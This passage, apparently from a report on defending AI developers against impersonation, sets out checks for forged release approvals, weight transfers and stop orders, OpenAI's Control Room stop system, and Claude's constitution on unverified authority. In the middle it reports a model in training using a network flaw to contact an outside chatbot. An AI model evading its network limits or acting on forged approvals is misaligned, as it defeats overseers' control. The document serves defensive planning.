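None of the frauds described in earlier sections targeted a body that oversees an AI developer. The impostors wanted money, private data or a brief rise in the price of bitcoin. Forging an approval to release an AI model would not directly earn anyone money, so criminals like these have less reason to try it.

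But an impersonator could have other motives. A thief might want the weights, a competitor might want a rival's product to fail in public, and an opponent of AI might want a model switched off. Anthropic's application to list its shares on Nasdaq adds a financial motive. Once the shares trade, a false announcement that an oversight body had halted the company's best model could lower the price, much as the false SEC post moved bitcoin, and let someone who had bet against the shares profit within minutes.

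The absence of a known case is also weak evidence of safety, because companies seldom publicise failed attempts. The better reply to the objection is that the basic checks take little time. Ten minutes of telephone calls for each of ten releases a year would total less than two hours, which is worth spending even if an attempt comes only once in several decades.

A more practical objection is that a release involves many people. Before a public release, OpenAI tests a model's alignment and safety, tries automated attacks on its most advanced models, and publishes the results in a document called a system card. Outside groups also test the most capable models. Someone who forged the last approval for an untested model would still have to get it past the people who prepare, configure and announce the release. In September 2026, CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety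 concerns* reported that the company had chosen not to release GPT-6.1 Astra. Because the decision was now public, an engineer who got a call the next day saying that the release was on again would have had good reason to doubt it.

How much this helps depends on whether the people involved check different things. If five teams each have an independent 20% chance of noticing a forged approval, there is a 67% chance that at least one of them will (1 − 0.8⁵). If all five check the same tracking system entry, where an attacker has written "approved by committee", that chance may be close to 20%. Bybit's signers had this problem because they all read the same altered page.

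The objection is weakest for copying weights. The files for a finished model already exist, so one person with enough access could possibly send them out of the company in a single operation, with no launch date, announcement or product page for colleagues to notice. This makes OpenAI's requirement for several approvers especially important. The approvers also need to see the destination, because they might all agree to send the model to an outside testing group without knowing that an attacker has substituted a different address.

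### A forged "go" and a forged "stop"

A forged "go" starts something that the real decision-makers never approved, and the harm continues until somebody reverses it, which may be impossible. When a forged "stop" interrupts something that should have continued, the loss ends once staff establish that the order was false. The developer can therefore limit the loss from false stops by checking the order quickly after stopping.

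OpenAI has built the technical means to quickly stop models used in its research. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, a central system tracks every research job in which a model is producing output, and can halt that output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The system acts on the infrastructure that runs the models, so it works even if a researcher's program has no stop function. OpenAI is trying to eliminate the delay, which comes from a cache that stores permissions for a short time. Because the system covers research, the 35-second figure does not show how quickly OpenAI could switch off a product that the public uses.

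Those 35 seconds begin only after someone decides to stop. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI model in training used a flaw in the network's configuration to send questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the work stopped only after two and a half hours. Judging what was happening evidently took far longer than 35 seconds. A ten-minute callback before each stop would take about 17 times as long as the technical delay, which is a good reason to call back afterwards instead.

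Control Room also stops model output if Control Room itself fails. This is safer because an attacker who disables it can't leave the models running with no way to stop them. But the attacker can still interrupt research by disabling it, so the company accepts a higher risk of false stops in exchange for a lower risk of losing control.

Genuine pauses can be long. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited a security incident and early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might have critical cyberattack capabilities. The company stopped one kind of training on its latest model for two weeks. After the September incident, it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October, or about 11 days. A forged pause should take up far less time. If staff pause at once and find out within an hour that nobody ordered it, they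 lose about 1/264 as much time as in an 11-day pause.

Stopping a model can also cause harm. OpenAI gives approved cyber defenders access to advanced capabilities through its Daybreak programme, and an attacker might want those defenders offline for an hour. A model might also be monitoring other models for misbehaviour. A stop order should therefore cover the smallest set of jobs that contains the reported danger, and no single order should be able to halt both a model and the system that monitors it. If hospitals or defenders rely on a service, the developer could switch it to an older model instead of cutting off access.

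It is better to leave an unconfirmed stop in place until an authorised person lifts it, and to contact more senior people if nobody answers. Letting the stop expire after an hour would limit the damage from a forgery, but someone could then defeat a genuine stop by keeping the telephones busy for an hour. Leaving stops in place makes false ones last longer when the right people are asleep, so the company needs enough people on call.

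Lifting a stop is a "go" decision, but staff may treat it too casually because it seems to restore normal service. An impostor can claim that the stop was a mistake or a forgery, which tired people want to believe during a real emergency. The person who asks to resume should therefore not be the person who confirms that it is safe, and staff should have a written explanation of what went wrong. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to write structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, a kind of training by trial and feedback. If the company follows that rule, an engineer who is told to restart can ask for the document. A forger would then have to imitate a familiar voice and also produce a technical argument that convinced specialists.

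### AI models as relying parties

The relying party may be an AI agent. A developer could use one to launch training jobs, watch for faults or prepare a release, and the agent might receive a message that the safety committee has approved the next step. A language model receives such a message as text like any other, and it can't call the committee's chair or check a signature unless someone has given it a suitable tool.

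Anthropic's constitution for Claude sets out how the company wants the model to behave. Under the version published in January 2026, Claude should assume by default that it is not talking to Anthropic, and should be suspicious of unverified claims that a message comes from the company. It can be less wary when a purported Anthropic instruction asks it to be more cautious, because it would be willing to follow that request from an ordinary user. A false claim that unlocks a risky action can do much more harm than one that leads Claude to decline an action, which is also the difference between a forged "go" and a forged "stop".

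The constitution also covers real insiders who lack authority. Anthropic's official decision-making processes have the final say on safety, so an employee who bypasses them doesn't speak for the company just by working there. If Claude has strong evidence that somebody has stolen its weights or is training it without authorisation, it should withdraw its help and become passive. It should still not deceive people, sabotage their work or resist shutdown, even if the person shutting it down lacks authority.

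These are the company's aims for the model and don't show how often Claude achieves them. A small failure rate could matter because a developer can run many copies of a model at once. OpenAI, for example, used 10,000 agents on one mathematical problem. If an attacker sends a forged approval to 10,000 copies, and each has an independent 0.1% chance of accepting it, the chance that at least one does is above 99.99%. In practice the copies share the same weaknesses, so a forgery that fools one may fool many, while another may fool none.

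Developers shouldn't rely on the model to judge whether an approval is genuine when ordinary software can check it. A release tool can verify the committee's signatures and block the release without them, whatever the model concludes. An attacker who misleads the model into requesting a release still needs the members' signing keys. Control Room handles stop orders similarly, by cutting off the model's output from outside, so a stop doesn't depend on the model recognising the order as genuine or agreeing with it.

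People who rely on agents should also be careful about what the agents report. If an agent tells the engineer that the committee has approved a release, the engineer has learned only that the agent received or produced that statement, and the signed record is still the evidence of the approval.

### Matching the check to the decision

The table applies the earlier formula for the confidence needed, *A* / (*A* + *R*), to five kinds of decision. The percentages depend on invented ratios of harm, and each developer would have to choose its own. A false acceptance is treated as 10 times as harmful as a false rejection for a release, 1,000 times for sending out weights and 100 times for lifting a stop. A false rejection is treated as 10 times as harmful as a false acceptance for a pause and 100 times for an emergency stop.

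| Decision | Cost of acting on a forgery | Cost of refusing a genuine order | Confidence needed | Proportionate check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release from the developer's own servers | An unapproved model is public until somebody switches it off | Usually a night's delay, or more harm if the release fixes a fault | 91% | Three members' signatures, a callback and an overnight hold |
| Sending weights outside the company | Nobody can recall the copy | Days of delay for a partner or the public | 99.9% | A signing ceremony before publication; for a private transfer, three signatures, a destination already on file and a hold of several days |
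| Pause in training | Computers stand idle until staff check | Training continues in conditions that may be unsafe | 9% | Pause at once, call back within an hour and get a signed decision the next day |
| Emergency stop | A short outage, which is worse for users who depend on the model | Serious harm continues | 1% | Stop the affected jobs at once and call back afterwards |
| Lifting a stop | The danger returns when staff think it is over | A longer outage | 99% | Three signatures, a written finding on the cause and confirmation from someone other than the requester |

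The confidence figures are better read as an order of strictness than as exact thresholds, because nobody can tell 99% from 99.9% confidence in a telephone call. The 99.9% figure means that a call isn't enough and that the approval has to come through a process an impostor can't complete by talking to one person.

A limit on copying speed would also help to protect weights. If the files total one terabyte and data can leave the network at no more than ten megabytes a second, copying them takes about 28 hours. Staff who discover a forged approval during that time can stop the transfer before the recipient has a complete copy. A developer that regularly moves weights between its own data centres would need faster links between them, with an equally strict check on any change to the list of destinations.

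Both the rules and the software should keep the checks for a release separate from those for an emergency stop. If one credential can authorize both, staff will either guard it so carefully that a stop becomes slow or share it so widely that a release becomes easy to forge. A dozen people can safely hold a credential that only authorizes emergency stops, provided that the company investigates each use.

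### The call at 22:00

The engineer can now deal with the call from someone who looks and sounds like the chair and wants the new model released tonight.

The engineer ends the call at 22:04 without agreeing to anything and checks the release system for a resolution that names this version of the model and carries three members' signatures. There isn't one, so the release can't go ahead tonight, and the engineer doesn't need to work out whether the face on the call was really the chair's.

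The engineer still makes the usual callback to find out what happened. The chair says the committee hasn't met since last week, and the engineer warns the secretary and the two colleagues who can also launch a model.

At 23:05, the engineer receives a text message in the secretary's name, saying that the model already in public use is giving people instructions for making a poison and that the chair wants it halted. After the earlier call, the engineer thinks the sender is probably the same impostor. But the chance that the report is true is more than 1%, so the engineer halts the model and then rings the secretary, who did not send the message.

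The engineer doesn't restart the model after that call, because a forged message can contain a true warning. The testing team takes about an hour to look for the supposed fault, finds nothing, and writes a short report. Lifting the stop requires three members' signatures, but only two members answer their phones after midnight. The third signs at 06:40, and the service returns after more than seven hours offline.

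After such an expensive false alarm, the committee might decide to keep three members on call at night, or to let two of them lift a stop when the testing team has found no fault. It could also give the secretary a credential for stop orders, so that the next one has better proof of its source than a name on a text message. The engineer should still act on an unsigned warning if it is plausible and the harm would be severe.

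If the call at 22:00 had been genuine, the engineer would have taken the same steps. The chair and the secretary would have confirmed the decision by telephone, three signatures would have reached the release system that evening, and the model would have been released at 09:00.
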